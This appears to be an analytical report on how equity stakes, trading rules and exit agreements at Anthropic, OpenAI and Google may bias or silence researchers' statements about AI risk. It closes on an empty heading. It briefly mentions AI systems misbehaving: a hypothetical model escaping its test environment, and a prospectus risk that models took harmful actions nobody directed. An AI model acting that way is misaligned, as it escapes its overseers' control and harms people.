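# How equity stakes and departure agreements affect what AI company researchers believe and say about risk

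## Background: pay in shares, limits on speech, and what needs to be shown

Companies that build advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, pay their researchers partly in equity, meaning shares in the company or rights whose value depends on those shares. Many of these researchers have also signed contracts that limit what they may say about their employer, sometimes long after they leave. Researchers at these companies test new systems for dangerous abilities and see the results first. Legislators, journalists and the public mostly learn of those results from the researchers or their employers. So it matters whether a researcher with several million dollars in company shares judges the danger differently from one with none, and whether a researcher who is worried feels free to say so.

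### How a researcher comes to own equity

In a share grant, a company promises an employee a number of shares, or of rights to shares, on stated conditions. The employee earns the right to keep them over a period set by the vesting schedule. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation*, a guide from a financial-advice site, describes the schedule common among technology companies, which runs over four years and gives nothing until the end of the first (the "cliff"). An employee awarded 20,000 shares would keep none after leaving at 11 months, but 5,000 after leaving at 12. The rest usually vest in instalments over three more years. Terms vary, and OpenAI used to make new staff wait six months for shares to start vesting but no longer does, according to Jacobs in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*.

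A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed exercise price, and it gains value as the share price rises above that price. *Stock Options, Restricted Stock, Phantom Stock, Stock Appreciation Rights (SARs)*, a guide from NCEO, a US organisation for employee ownership, gives the example of a grant of 1,000 options with an exercise price of $10. If the share price is $25 after seven years, the employee can pay $10,000 for shares worth $25,000, a gain, or "spread", of $15 a share. The options are not worth exercising if the share price is below $10. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to deliver a share once the employee meets stated conditions, usually continued employment. An RSU typically has no exercise price, so it keeps some value as long as the share does.

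Options lose a larger proportion of their value than RSUs when bad news lowers the share price. If the share price in NCEO's example falls from $25 to $20, a thousand RSUs lose a fifth of their value, while the thousand options lose a third, falling from $15,000 to $10,000. The difference nearly disappears for early staff with very low exercise prices. Anthropic's outstanding options had an average exercise price of $2.89, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026), and at any share price far above that, an option's value changes by almost the same percentage as a share's.

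For years, OpenAI gave employees profit participation units (PPUs) instead of shares. A PPU was a claim on future profits up to a cap. According to National Law Review's *Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive Compensation* (2026), OpenAI converted its PPUs into ordinary equity in October 2025, which removed the cap, and moved to restricted stock units (RSUs) in January 2026. Holders now gain from any further rise in the company's value. Anthropic pays in options and, increasingly for later hires, in RSUs.

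Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell because they have no public market, and the value of any shares a holder cannot sell still depends on how the company does. Holders usually sell through a tender offer, an organised sale in which they may sell some of their equity to an outside investor or to the company itself. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had arranged for SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, to buy staff shares at $210 each from people who had received their RSUs more than two years earlier. Anthropic bought shares from its own staff in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*, staff needed two years' service and could sell at most a fifth of their holding, up to $2 million.

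An initial public offering (IPO) lets shareholders sell on a public market, but insiders usually first sign a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period, most often 180 days. Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that Anthropic priced its shares at $83 in November 2026. Anthropic released shares for sale in stages instead of using a single lock-up period. Eligible staff could sell up to 10% from the first trading day and a further 35% after the annual results for 2026, as IBTimes UK reported from the prospectus. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists later batches that depend on further results and set dates. Outside the early windows, according to Mint, most staff must use a preset trading plan, which fixes the number of shares, the price and the date at least 30 days ahead, and in many cases 60. Such plans keep employees from trading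 on inside information, so a researcher who finds something alarming in a test cannot quickly sell before the news gets out, and bears the fall in price along with other shareholders.

An employee who resigns ordinarily loses unvested equity and keeps the rest. Forfeiture is the loss of equity, including vested equity, because the holder did not meet a contract condition. OpenAI told former staff in 2024 that it would not impose forfeiture on them for speaking out, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). If a researcher with $5 million in vested shares gives a public warning that lowers the company's value by 1%, the fall in price costs that researcher $50,000, while forfeiture would cost the whole $5 million. So even if researchers speak frankly while holding ordinary shares, we could infer little from that about how the threat of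 forfeiture affects them.

### Confidentiality, non-disparagement and waivers

Limits on speech can appear in the contract an employee signs on joining, in the papers that come with an equity grant, or in an exit agreement. An exit agreement is a contract that the company offers to a departing employee, and it often includes a waiver of legal claims. People often call all of these terms "the NDA", but they differ greatly. A confidentiality clause forbids revealing specified non-public information. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticizing a company, even when the criticism is true and uses only public information. In a waiver, also called a general release, the employee gives up the right to sue. The examples below assume that the speaker has signed only one of these terms.

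| Term | A sentence it would forbid | A sentence it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality clause | "The model due out in March escaped from its test environment twice." | "Going by what it has published, the company tests its models too little." |
| Non-disparagement clause | "Going by what it has published, the company tests its models too little." | "I worked on the company's safety tests for three years." |
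| Waiver of legal claims | "The company dismissed me unlawfully and owes me damages," in a lawsuit over a past dismissal | "The company dismissed me unlawfully and owes me damages," in a newspaper interview |

A non-disparagement clause on its own bars criticism of the company but allows praise. In one respect this is worse for public knowledge than a plain duty of secrecy, because outsiders who don't know about the clause may assume that people who don't criticize the company are content with it. Combined with a confidentiality clause, it bars most of what a critical insider could usefully tell the public.

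A true statement can breach a non-disparagement clause, whereas defamation requires a false statement of fact. Mintz (2025), a US law firm, advises drafting these clauses broadly to cover opinions as well as facts, and National Law Review's *Negotiating and Enforcing Anti-Disparagement Clauses* notes that many courts have held true statements to be disparaging. The U.S. Code's *Speak Out Act*, a 2022 law about harassment disputes, also defines these clauses by whether a statement is negative, not whether it is false. Employers have difficulty proving the financial harm a remark caused, and the National Law Review primer suggests writing a fixed sum of damages into the contract. A term that forfeits vested equity would have a similar effect, because the company could take the equity without first proving its own loss.

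The EEOC, the US agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination, explains in *Q&A-Understanding Waivers of Discrimination Claims in Employee Severance Agreements* that a valid waiver requires "consideration", something of value to which the employee is not already entitled, such as severance pay. Vested equity fits this requirement poorly, since the employee has normally earned it already. A waiver cannot cover future claims or stop anyone from filing a discrimination charge with the agency or testifying in its investigations. Such a charge is one kind of protected disclosure, a report of wrongdoing or danger that the law shields from retaliation and contractual bans. A waiver does not by itself stop employees from speaking, but it does prevent lawsuits over the waived claims, and lawsuits are one way internal documents reach the public.

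### Open science and salaried research

Contracts aside, academic scientists have an incentive to publish that is weaker for company researchers. Open science gives priority credit to whoever first publishes a result, and careers depend on that credit. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) treat the rule of priority as an incentive scheme for disclosure, because a scientist who withholds a finding gets no credit for it and may lose priority to a rival. Dasgupta and David (1985), in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, contrasted the scientific community with a technological one concerned with the private income from discoveries. A company pays its researcher a salary whether or not a result is published, normally owns the result, and decides who outside may see it. David (2003), in *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"*, argues for rapid disclosure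 because secrecy prevents others from discarding unreliable findings and building on reliable ones. The contrast is one of degree, since AI companies publish a good deal and their researchers receive priority credit for it. But those researchers need permission to publish, and in economists' models, the choice between publication and silence depends on what the person who gives permission stands to gain.

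### Four routes from pay and contracts to public ignorance

If AI company researchers' public statements understate the danger, there could be several quite different explanations, and evidence for one may not support another.

The stake may cause biased judgement, which is a shift in what a person believes caused by what that person stands to gain. A researcher affected this way might look at an ambiguous test result and sincerely conclude that it is unimportant. The best support would come from an experiment that gives some people a stake at random and finds that they privately estimate the danger as lower than others with the same information do, even when they are paid for accurate answers. Evidence from within a company could show that researchers who sold their shares then raised their estimates by more than colleagues who kept theirs. Estimates that did not change as people gained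 or lost stakes would count against the idea. A finding that staff worry less than outsiders would be weak evidence, because staff may know more about the safeguards.

An equity stake should lower an employee's estimate of the risks that would cost the employer money if people took them seriously, for example through a delayed release or a strict new law. It need not lower their estimate of AI risk in general. Talk of danger can also imply that the technology is capable, and a shareholder can believe both that AI is very dangerous and that a competitor is the one to worry about. An employee who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% may therefore still be biased.

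A researcher may also see the danger clearly but disclose less than they know or believe, which is called selective disclosure. This can happen even if no clause forbids speaking, because concern about the share price or the next grant may be enough. Evidence that equity causes it would be internal memos or anonymous survey answers that are graver than the same person's public statements, with a gap that widens as the equity at stake grows. Matching private and public statements would count against selective disclosure, while an equally wide gap among staff with no equity would suggest that loyalty or career worries are the cause instead. Selective disclosure and biased judgement call for different remedies. An anonymous hotline can bring out a warning that someone is holding back, but it does nothing for a person who sincerely sees no danger.

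A contract may also forbid the speech. Reading the clause establishes that a ban exists, but the signer may have had nothing to say. Stronger evidence would be people coming forward soon after a company releases them from the clause, with information they had all along, or a higher rate of warnings in places whose law voids such clauses than in comparable places where it does not. If people add nothing once they are free to talk, or if signers criticise the company anyway, the clause probably matters less than its wording suggests. The National Law Review primer observes that non-disparagement clauses are common and seldom reach court. This does not show that they are harmless, because a clause that everybody obeyed would never reach court.

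Finally, the terms can affect who joins, stays and leaves. This selection can change the views found inside a company even if nobody changes their mind or keeps quiet. If people who think a company is reckless turn down its offers or resign, those who remain can honestly report that they are not very worried. Vesting can have the opposite effect by keeping worried people at the company until their next shares vest. Evidence for selection would be that candidates' views on risk, recorded before they receive an offer, predict who accepts. Departures that cluster just after vesting dates and tender offers would show that equity keeps people from leaving sooner, though one would still need to know what those who left thought about risk. If those who accept and those who refuse hold the same views, and those who leave are no more worried than those who stay, selection explains little. Where selection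 does occur, it can compound the effect of exit agreements, because the most worried people are then the most likely to leave and so to be presented with one.

### Why direct tests are scarce

The obvious study would compare the risk estimates of AI researchers who hold a lot of equity with those of researchers who hold little. But it would have to rely on what researchers say they believe, and whether they say it honestly is part of the question. Anonymous surveys help if staff trust the anonymity, but people on a team of a dozen may not.

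Companies also do not grant equity at random. Senior people and people with rival offers get more, and the earliest staff tend to hold options at the lowest exercise prices. Those early staff may have joined because they took the danger unusually seriously, or because they had unusual faith in the founders. A correlation between stake and opinion, positive or negative, would therefore not show whether the stake caused the opinion.

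Silence is even harder to study because it leaves no record. To outsiders, a researcher who withholds a warning looks the same as one who has nothing to warn about. An investigator can count the researchers who spoke up but not those who had concerns and kept quiet, and so cannot calculate what share of warnings were withheld.

That is why evidence has to come from other people with financial stakes. In a laboratory, experimenters can assign stakes at random and record what participants privately think, but the sums are small and nobody's career is at risk. Professions such as medicine, auditing and stock analysis involve real money and careers, and their judgments can sometimes be checked. For example, a stock analyst's profit forecast can be compared with the actual profit within a year or so. An AI researcher's estimate of catastrophic risk may never be corrected by an outcome. Slow feedback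 probably leaves more room for bias, so evidence from other professions would tend to understate the bias at AI companies, but this is a guess because hardly anyone has been able to test the researchers there.

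## Financial filings: how far researchers' wealth depends on company valuation

The size of the stakes that might bias AI company researchers is partly on record. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, because it planned to sell shares to the public. The filing and its later amendments give totals for the options and RSUs that staff hold. The figures for OpenAI are rougher and come mostly from press reports.

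### What Anthropic's staff hold in total

On 30 June 2026, the outstanding options had a paper gain of $98.2 billion before tax, including $50.1 billion on options that had already vested, according to IBTimes UK. By 30 September, the gain had reached $119 billion, including about $73 billion on vested options, and the average exercise price was $2.91, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*.

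The average includes large differences between people who joined early and those who joined late. Options that Anthropic granted up to the end of 2023 had an average exercise price of 52 cents, and those it granted in 2024 averaged $1.30. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026) calculates that, adjusted for a ten-for-one share split, investors paid $5.61 a share in March 2025, $25.91 in February 2026 and $58.90 in May 2026. The public paid $83 a share in November 2026, while someone who received options in 2024 had the right to buy at about $1.30.

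Anthropic had 1.77 billion options and 1.03 billion RSUs outstanding at the end of September, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026). At $83 a share, these are worth $232.5 billion before exercise costs, so a 1% fall in the share price costs their holders about $2.3 billion.

NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026) describes two conditions on the RSUs. Most require the holder to work at the company for four years, and the company also had to list its shares. Until November 2026, holders could therefore be paid only if the listing went ahead. A warning that delayed the listing would have postponed the whole payout, even if it barely changed what investors thought Anthropic was worth. The listing has removed that condition, but the service condition remains. NDTV Profit reports that holders of 1.03 billion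 RSUs had not yet met it on the day trading began. At $83 each, those RSUs are worth about $85 billion, and their holders must stay at the company to collect it.

Anthropic staff had one large chance to sell shares before the listing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that the company was planning a tender offer at a valuation of at least $350 billion. When the offer closed in April, current and former employees and some other shareholders had sold 179.9 million shares at $25.91 each, for a total of $4.66 billion. Protos noted that the sellers included Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president.

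Employees offered fewer shares than the buyers wanted, according to TenderOffer.co (2026), a website that summarised a Bloomberg report. If that second-hand account is right, staff chose some of their exposure to the share price. They may have kept shares for tax reasons or because they expected the price to rise, among other possible reasons. The same shares sold for more than three times as much in November. This choice complicates any comparison between people with large and small holdings, because those who kept their shares may already have been more confident about the company.

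### Who holds the shares

The filing does not show how the equity is spread across the workforce or separate researchers from other staff. It gives the holdings of a few executives, such as the 14 million options that Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, received in 2024 at $1.30 each, worth more than $1 billion at the listing price. Anthropic also offered equity to administrators. In May 2024 it advertised a job that involved managing calendars and expense claims, at a salary of $140,000 to $190,000, and described equity as a major part of the pay on top of salary.

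Dividing $232.5 billion by the 5,300 people who worked at Anthropic in September gives nearly $44 million each, a figure that circulated widely after the listing. This average is a poor guide to a typical employee's holdings. It includes unvested equity and doesn't account for awards that former staff still hold, shares that current staff already own outright, or when people joined. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so at least four-fifths of the present staff arrived after the cheapest options were gone. A few hundred early employees with very large holdings could pull the average far above what most people have.

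Two outside firms have tried to estimate the distribution. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimates that 598 employees other than the founders hold at least $100 million each. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that roughly 2,800 current and former employees hold at least $1 million in vested equity. The two estimates count different things, since Sacra leaves out unvested equity, includes people who have left, assumes a valuation of $1.35 trillion and sets its threshold a hundred times lower. Both firms had to guess how many options people had exercised, how much equity they had sold in tender offers and how many had stayed. Reuters, whose report The Business Times carried, could not verify either estimate.

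Hill's number looks high, since it equals nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2024. It could be right only if holdings of more than a million shares were normal among early staff or common among senior people who joined later. The disclosed pool is large enough to allow this, since 598 people with $100 million each would need about $60 billion, but that does not make it likely. Sacra's more modest claim is easier to believe. Even the lower figure is large for the purposes of studying bias, because a vested holding of $1 million is more than five years' pay at the top of the administrator's salary range.

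Anthropic appears to accept that a financial interest can affect decisions about safety. Its filing describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect a majority of the board, as having "financially disinterested trustees". The researchers who build and test its models do have a financial interest in the share price.

### OpenAI and Google

Payouts on the PPUs held by OpenAI's staff were once capped. Suppose a PPU could pay out at most $1 million, and the company had done well enough for the holder to expect that much. Further growth would add nothing, while a collapse could still wipe out the payout. That holder would have a reason to be cautious, at least about the company's finances. The reason disappeared along with the cap when OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. It is unclear how many staff were near their cap, and therefore how many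 people's incentives changed.

OpenAI has bought back or arranged the sale of staff shares several times. In the latest large round, in August 2026, it bought $7 billion of shares from employees (Rahmoune, 2026, *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés*). Two months earlier, *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) put the amount cashed out by OpenAI and Anthropic staff at $14 billion. Employees who sold have money that no longer depends on their employer, though the totals do not show how many sold or how much they kept.

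Equity awards at OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis relayed in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee* (2025). That is 34 times the average at 18 large technology companies in the year before they listed. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports a more recent figure from the UK subsidiary's accounts. The subsidiary spent £258 million on an average of 110 staff in 2025, or about £2.3 million each, mostly in salaries and share awards. These are yearly costs, so they can't be compared directly with the $44 million at Anthropic, which is what people had accumulated. They also don't isolate researchers, though they do include people whose job is to assess danger. OpenAI advertised the post of Head of Preparedness, which works on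 AI risk, at $555,000 a year plus equity.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research unit, has no share price of its own. It belongs to Alphabet, which earns most of its revenue from advertising. If DeepMind made up a fifth of Alphabet's value (an assumed figure), news that cut the unit's worth by 10% would lower Alphabet's share price by about 2%. A researcher with $5 million in Alphabet shares would lose $100,000, while someone with the same amount in a company that did only AI would lose $500,000. This assumes the rest of Alphabet keeps its value, but the damage might well spread, since Google uses its AI models in its other products. Alphabet was also set to become Anthropic's largest shareholder, according to NDTV Profit, so trouble at that competitor can cost Google's staff a little.

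### What a fall in the share price costs

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. They closed that day at $97.17, 17.1% above the $83 offering price, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* (2026). In a hypothetical example, three employees each hold 100,000 vested options or shares at that closing price, and bad news then lowers the price by 10%, to $87.45.

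| Holding | Paper gain or value at $97.17 | After a 10% fall | Loss | Loss as a proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 options, exercise price $2.91 | $9.43 million | $8.45 million | $972,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 options, exercise price $83 | $1.42 million | $0.45 million | $972,000 | 69% |
| 100,000 shares from vested RSUs | $9.72 million | $8.75 million | $972,000 | 10% |

All three lose the same sum on paper. Someone who thinks in dollars has the same reason to dislike the news in each case, while someone who thinks about how much of their gain is left will feel it far more with the $83 options. The order reverses if the fall is severe. Once the price has dropped by about 15%, the second employee's paper gain is zero and cannot go lower, whereas the first still has more than $7.9 million to lose. So a high exercise price makes a moderate setback painful but limits the cost of a disaster.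 (The table slightly overstates the second employee's loss, because an option with years left to run is worth more than its paper gain. The price may recover.)

Few Anthropic employees are likely to hold options at $83, since the company had moved towards RSUs by then. Most employees with options resemble the first employee.

The value of such holdings swung much more in the first weeks of trading. The share price fell below $83 on 24 November during a wider fall in technology shares (The Straits Times, *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*). At that point the $83 options would have had no paper gain. The price touched $73.85 the next day (CNA, *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*), but closed at $121.04 on 3 December (UA.News, *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*). Between 25 November and 3 December, the first employee's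 paper gain rose from $7.1 million to $11.8 million.

A warning that lowered the price by 1% would cost that employee about $97,000 at the first-day close, or roughly a fiftieth of the swing. Volatility would not reduce this loss, which would add to the effect of any other market movements. But because of the volatility, the employee might never be able to tell how much money speaking out had cost, and outsiders would struggle to find the effect of most warnings in the share price.

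A vague warning may not affect the share price. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that the prospectus lists 88 risks, the first being that Anthropic's models have behaved in unintended ways and may do so again, including by taking harmful actions that nobody directed. Investors had that disclosure available when they bought the shares. A specific, unpublished test result could move the price more.

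### Selling, trading plans and pledges to charity

The rules on selling determine how long an employee's wealth stays exposed to the share price. After selling as much as the two early windows allow, the first employee in the example would still have 55,000 options and would lose about $534,000 if the price fell 10% from $97.17. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The largest release, of up to 3 billion shares held by early holders of all kinds, comes after the results for the first quarter of 2027 and no later than 17 May, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), a German market report. The seven founders each sold about $280 million of shares in the offering but must keep most of the rest for a year.

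Companies usually reserve preset trading plans for senior executives and let other employees trade freely during certain periods. Anthropic requires most staff to use the plans, according to Mint, partly so that executives can discuss sensitive information with them more openly, since nobody can trade on it the next morning. Teresa Greenip, a wealth manager who advises Anthropic employees, made the same point to Business Insider, referring mainly to financial information.

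If it works as intended, the policy could leave researchers better informed about their own company than researchers elsewhere, but it doesn't make that information public, and it keeps their wealth tied to the company's valuation for longer. Staff can set up a plan only in a five-day window around each quarter's results, and many must then wait 60 days before selling. A researcher who becomes worried just after a window closes might therefore be unable to sell anything for nearly five months. Under US rules, a plan also protects its owner only if they had no important inside information when adopting it, so a researcher who already knows of an alarming result may be unable to start one until the result is public. The plans might also delay warnings, since an employee with a large sale scheduled has a reason to say nothing until it goes through. No evidence has emerged that anyone has done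 this.

Selling shares makes an employee less dependent on the company's valuation only if the money goes into other investments. An employee who has moved half of a $10 million holding into other investments loses $500,000 instead of $1 million when the company's shares fall by 10%. The protection is weaker if those investments are also in technology, as the November fall showed, and news that led to strict regulation of AI would probably lower the value of several AI companies at once. None of the filings show what else employees own, so we can't tell from them what proportion of a researcher's wealth depends on the employer. A young researcher who joined early and has sold little probably has most of their wealth in the company.

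Anthropic matches the shares that its employees donate to charity, and about half of its staff take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. The company gives three shares for each one that longer-serving employees donate. Protos reports that the match is one for one for people whose offer letters date from 17 May 2024 or later. Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to honour pledges that staff made before 30 September 2026. TechCrunch estimated that staff may have pledged about $23 billion and that the company's match could be about $53 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. Both amounts depend on the share price when the shares are transferred and on whether staff keep their pledges.

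A long-serving employee with 100,000 vested shares who pledges half of them would lose about $486,000 if the share price fell 10% from $97.17, half as much as before the pledge. The charities, which would receive 200,000 shares counting the match, would lose $1.94 million. The pledge therefore leaves an employee who cares only about personal wealth with less to lose from bad news, but one who cares equally about the charities' money has two and a half times as much at stake as before.

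This matters more at Anthropic than it might elsewhere, because interviews by TechCrunch suggest that much of the money will go to AI safety research and to groups connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the money available. A researcher could believe that a high share price will pay for work that makes AI safer, and so have an unselfish reason to doubt that a worrying result is serious. The founders are in a similar position on a larger scale, since they have said they will give away 80% of their equity, a commitment worth $112 billion at the listing price, although the pledges are not binding.

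## Contract documents: what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google asked staff to sign

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI could lose all their equity, including what had vested, if they refused to sign an agreement that banned criticism of the company, or if they signed and then broke it. A fall in the share price, by comparison, costs a researcher part of their equity's value. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), published by the US news site Vox, made the agreement public on 17 May. Five days later, Vox published Kelsey Piper's second report along with the main documents.

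### What OpenAI staff accepted along with their equity

OpenAI's staff held their PPUs through holding companies named Aestas. Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the units vested on the usual four-year schedule, and anyone who left lost the unvested ones. Section 7.5(c) also required former employees to sign a general release of claims against the company and its other members within 60 days of leaving. If they didn't sign, the company would cancel all their units, including vested ones, as of the day they left, and they would have to return any payments received on the units since then.

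An employee who read this clause on joining could reasonably have expected to sign a waiver of legal claims and nothing more, since the clause doesn't mention criticism or secrecy. But the release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", so the employee was in effect agreeing to sign a document that OpenAI would write later. OpenAI promised only that the release would preserve a few rights, such as the right to sue over anything the company did after the person left. OpenAI could argue that the word "acceptable" obliged employees to accept a ban on criticism, but a former employee could reply that a release of claims is a familiar kind of document that doesn't include such a ban.

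The agreement gave the company several other powers over people's units. Vox reported that OpenAI could reduce to zero the vested equity of any employee it dismissed. Under the wording of the Aestas agreement, the company could do this only if it also removed the person as a member on one of a few listed grounds. One of those grounds was very broad. It applied if the company decided in good faith that keeping the person as a member would be "materially adverse" to its interests, and a company might well think that of a prominent critic.

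Holders also needed OpenAI's consent to transfer their units, and the company chose who could take part in each tender offer, how many units they could sell and at what price. A person excluded from the offers would still own a claim on future profits, but OpenAI warned on the first page of the agreement that it might never make a profit and had no duty to pay one out. It could also buy out a former employee's units at any time for their market value, which would end that person's share in any later growth.

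### The release OpenAI presented on departure

When an employee resigned in 2024, OpenAI sent a letter that repeated the 60-day rule, then a "General Release". In the version that OpenAI (2024) used for one departing employee, the company offered no severance pay and only let the employee keep their vested units in return for signing. Vested equity is doubtful payment for a waiver, because most people at technology companies regard it as already theirs. OpenAI's best answer would be that, under the Aestas agreement, the units weren't fully the employee's until they signed.

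The release began with a waiver of legal claims, including claims for wrongful dismissal, retaliation and whistleblowing, as far as the law allows. If managers had punished a researcher for raising a safety problem, signing would remove most of the researcher's chances to sue over the punishment.

Four further terms limited what the person could say or do:

- They had to keep the terms of the release secret "now and forever". They could tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and their immediate family, but if a relative repeated the terms to anyone else, that counted as the signer's own breach.
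- They could not reveal confidential information without written consent from OpenAI's chief operating officer. The examples of such information went well beyond trade secrets, to policies, staffing, operational procedures, practices and "philosophies".
- They could not make disparaging or derogatory statements to any third party about OpenAI, its officers, its employees or its investors. This ban had no end date.
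- They could not interfere with OpenAI's relationships with current or prospective employees, suppliers or investors.

Together these terms left departing staff very little they could say. Suppose a researcher resigned because managers had cut the safety tests on a new model from six weeks to one. The length of the tests is an operational procedure, so revealing it would breach confidentiality. Saying only that OpenAI tests its models too hastily could be disparagement. Advising a friend against a job on the testing team might count as interference with a prospective employee. Explaining their silence by saying they had promised not to criticize the company would reveal a term of the release. Piper reported that even acknowledging the agreement was a violation. That goes slightly further than the wording of this version, but the difference is small in practice.

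The ban on disparagement covered only statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", so a former employee could argue that a sober technical warning fell outside it. But if OpenAI established a breach, it could take back the employee's equity units. A private arbitrator in San Francisco would decide the case instead of a court, so any ruling might never have become public. The loser would generally pay the winner's legal fees. Even a former employee with a good case therefore had a strong reason not to test it.

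The release also made exceptions for official channels. The signer could still file charges with US federal and state agencies, give them information and take part in their investigations, but gave up any money that an agency might win on their behalf. OpenAI acknowledged any legal right that a contract cannot remove. Whistleblowers later complained to the US securities regulator about OpenAI's agreements. The exceptions would help someone with evidence of a crime much more than someone worried about a danger that no law yet covered and no agency had the job of investigating. They did not cover talking to a journalist.

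### The pressure to sign, and Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

The Aestas agreement gave people 60 days to sign a release, but the release expired after seven days. In two cases that Vox reviewed, former employees asked for another week or two to study the papers or find a lawyer. An OpenAI representative told one that the company required a signature within seven days. The other received an email warning that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that a threat to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

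Most people signed. When one person refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI sent him new papers. It no longer mentioned cancelling his units, but told him he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. This let OpenAI say truthfully that it had not taken anyone's equity. Since tender offers were practically the only way to turn units into money, the financial effect on him could have been almost as bad as cancellation. Vox could not establish who at the company had authorised the new threat.

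Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in 2024, also refused to sign. He wrote that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than people. According to Piper, he confirmed publicly that leaving without signing meant giving up what would probably have been a huge sum. OpenAI later said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would, whether or not they had signed. If so, he kept his units, but he made his decision before OpenAI said this, when everything he had been told indicated that he would lose them.

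Anyone who had signed would have risked their equity by confirming that the agreement existed, so the terms could stay hidden as long as everybody signed. Because Kokotajlo refused, he could discuss them without breaking a promise. But we can learn little from his case about how a typical departing employee weighed the choice, because he put an unusually high value on being free to speak, and we have mostly not heard from people who valued it less.

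### Sam Altman's account and the documents he signed

On 18 May 2024, the day after the first report, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman apologised on social media. He wrote that the company had never taken back vested equity and that the provision for cancelling it should never have been in its exit documents. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

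The signatures make both accounts hard to accept in full. Kwon's name is on the 2024 resignation letter, a short document that plainly states the 60-day rule on its first page. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the release for the company. Vox pointed out that all three signatures on the Aestas agreement's signature page were Altman's. Gizmodo took the leaked documents to suggest that Altman did know.

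That reading is plausible, but a signature is weak evidence of what the signer knew or intended. The cancellation clause is on page 51 of a long legal agreement, and chief executives sign many documents without reading them closely. The signature does establish that Altman approved the power to cancel vested units 13 months before he said he was unaware of it. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses got into the agreement without his knowledge and did not get a direct answer.

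Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, has since made a stronger accusation. He stated in a court declaration that Altman "had directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the exit practices and how involved he was in them (Fortune, 2025). Markov was in a position to know what Altman told staff. But he was working for Anthropic by then, and his declaration was part of a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, so he had reasons to think badly of the company.

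Whether Altman knew that departing employees were getting emails about losing their equity matters more for his reputation than for researchers' freedom to speak. An employee who got one of these emails faced the same choice either way.

### What OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI initially told Piper that it had never cancelled a current or former employee's vested equity, and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told her they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked OpenAI whether it was, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

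The claim that OpenAI never cancelled anyone's units may well be true, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. Under the Aestas agreement, anyone who did not sign within 60 days was supposed to lose their units. So either hardly anyone missed the deadline, or the company chose not to apply its own rule. If the threat of losing their units led nearly everyone to sign in time, OpenAI would never have needed to cancel any.

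OpenAI retreated further on 22 and 23 May. It wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units "regardless of whether you executed the Agreement", according to CNBC, which saw the memo. It also removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers and released former employees from those they had already signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". A mutual clause also bars the company from criticizing the former employee. People usually get one by negotiating, so the exception probably applied mostly to senior staff, who may have known the most.

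The release from non-disparagement did not lift the duty of confidentiality, so former researchers still could not reveal unpublished test results. It also did not settle who could sell their equity. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", but this statement does not mention people who refuse to sign or who criticize the company. Some former employees told Vox that they were still nervous because the company had given up only one of its ways of punishing them.

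OpenAI converted its PPUs into ordinary equity in October 2025, so the 2023 agreement may no longer govern what staff hold. But anyone who left before May 2024 left under the old terms and had to decide what to say on that basis.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

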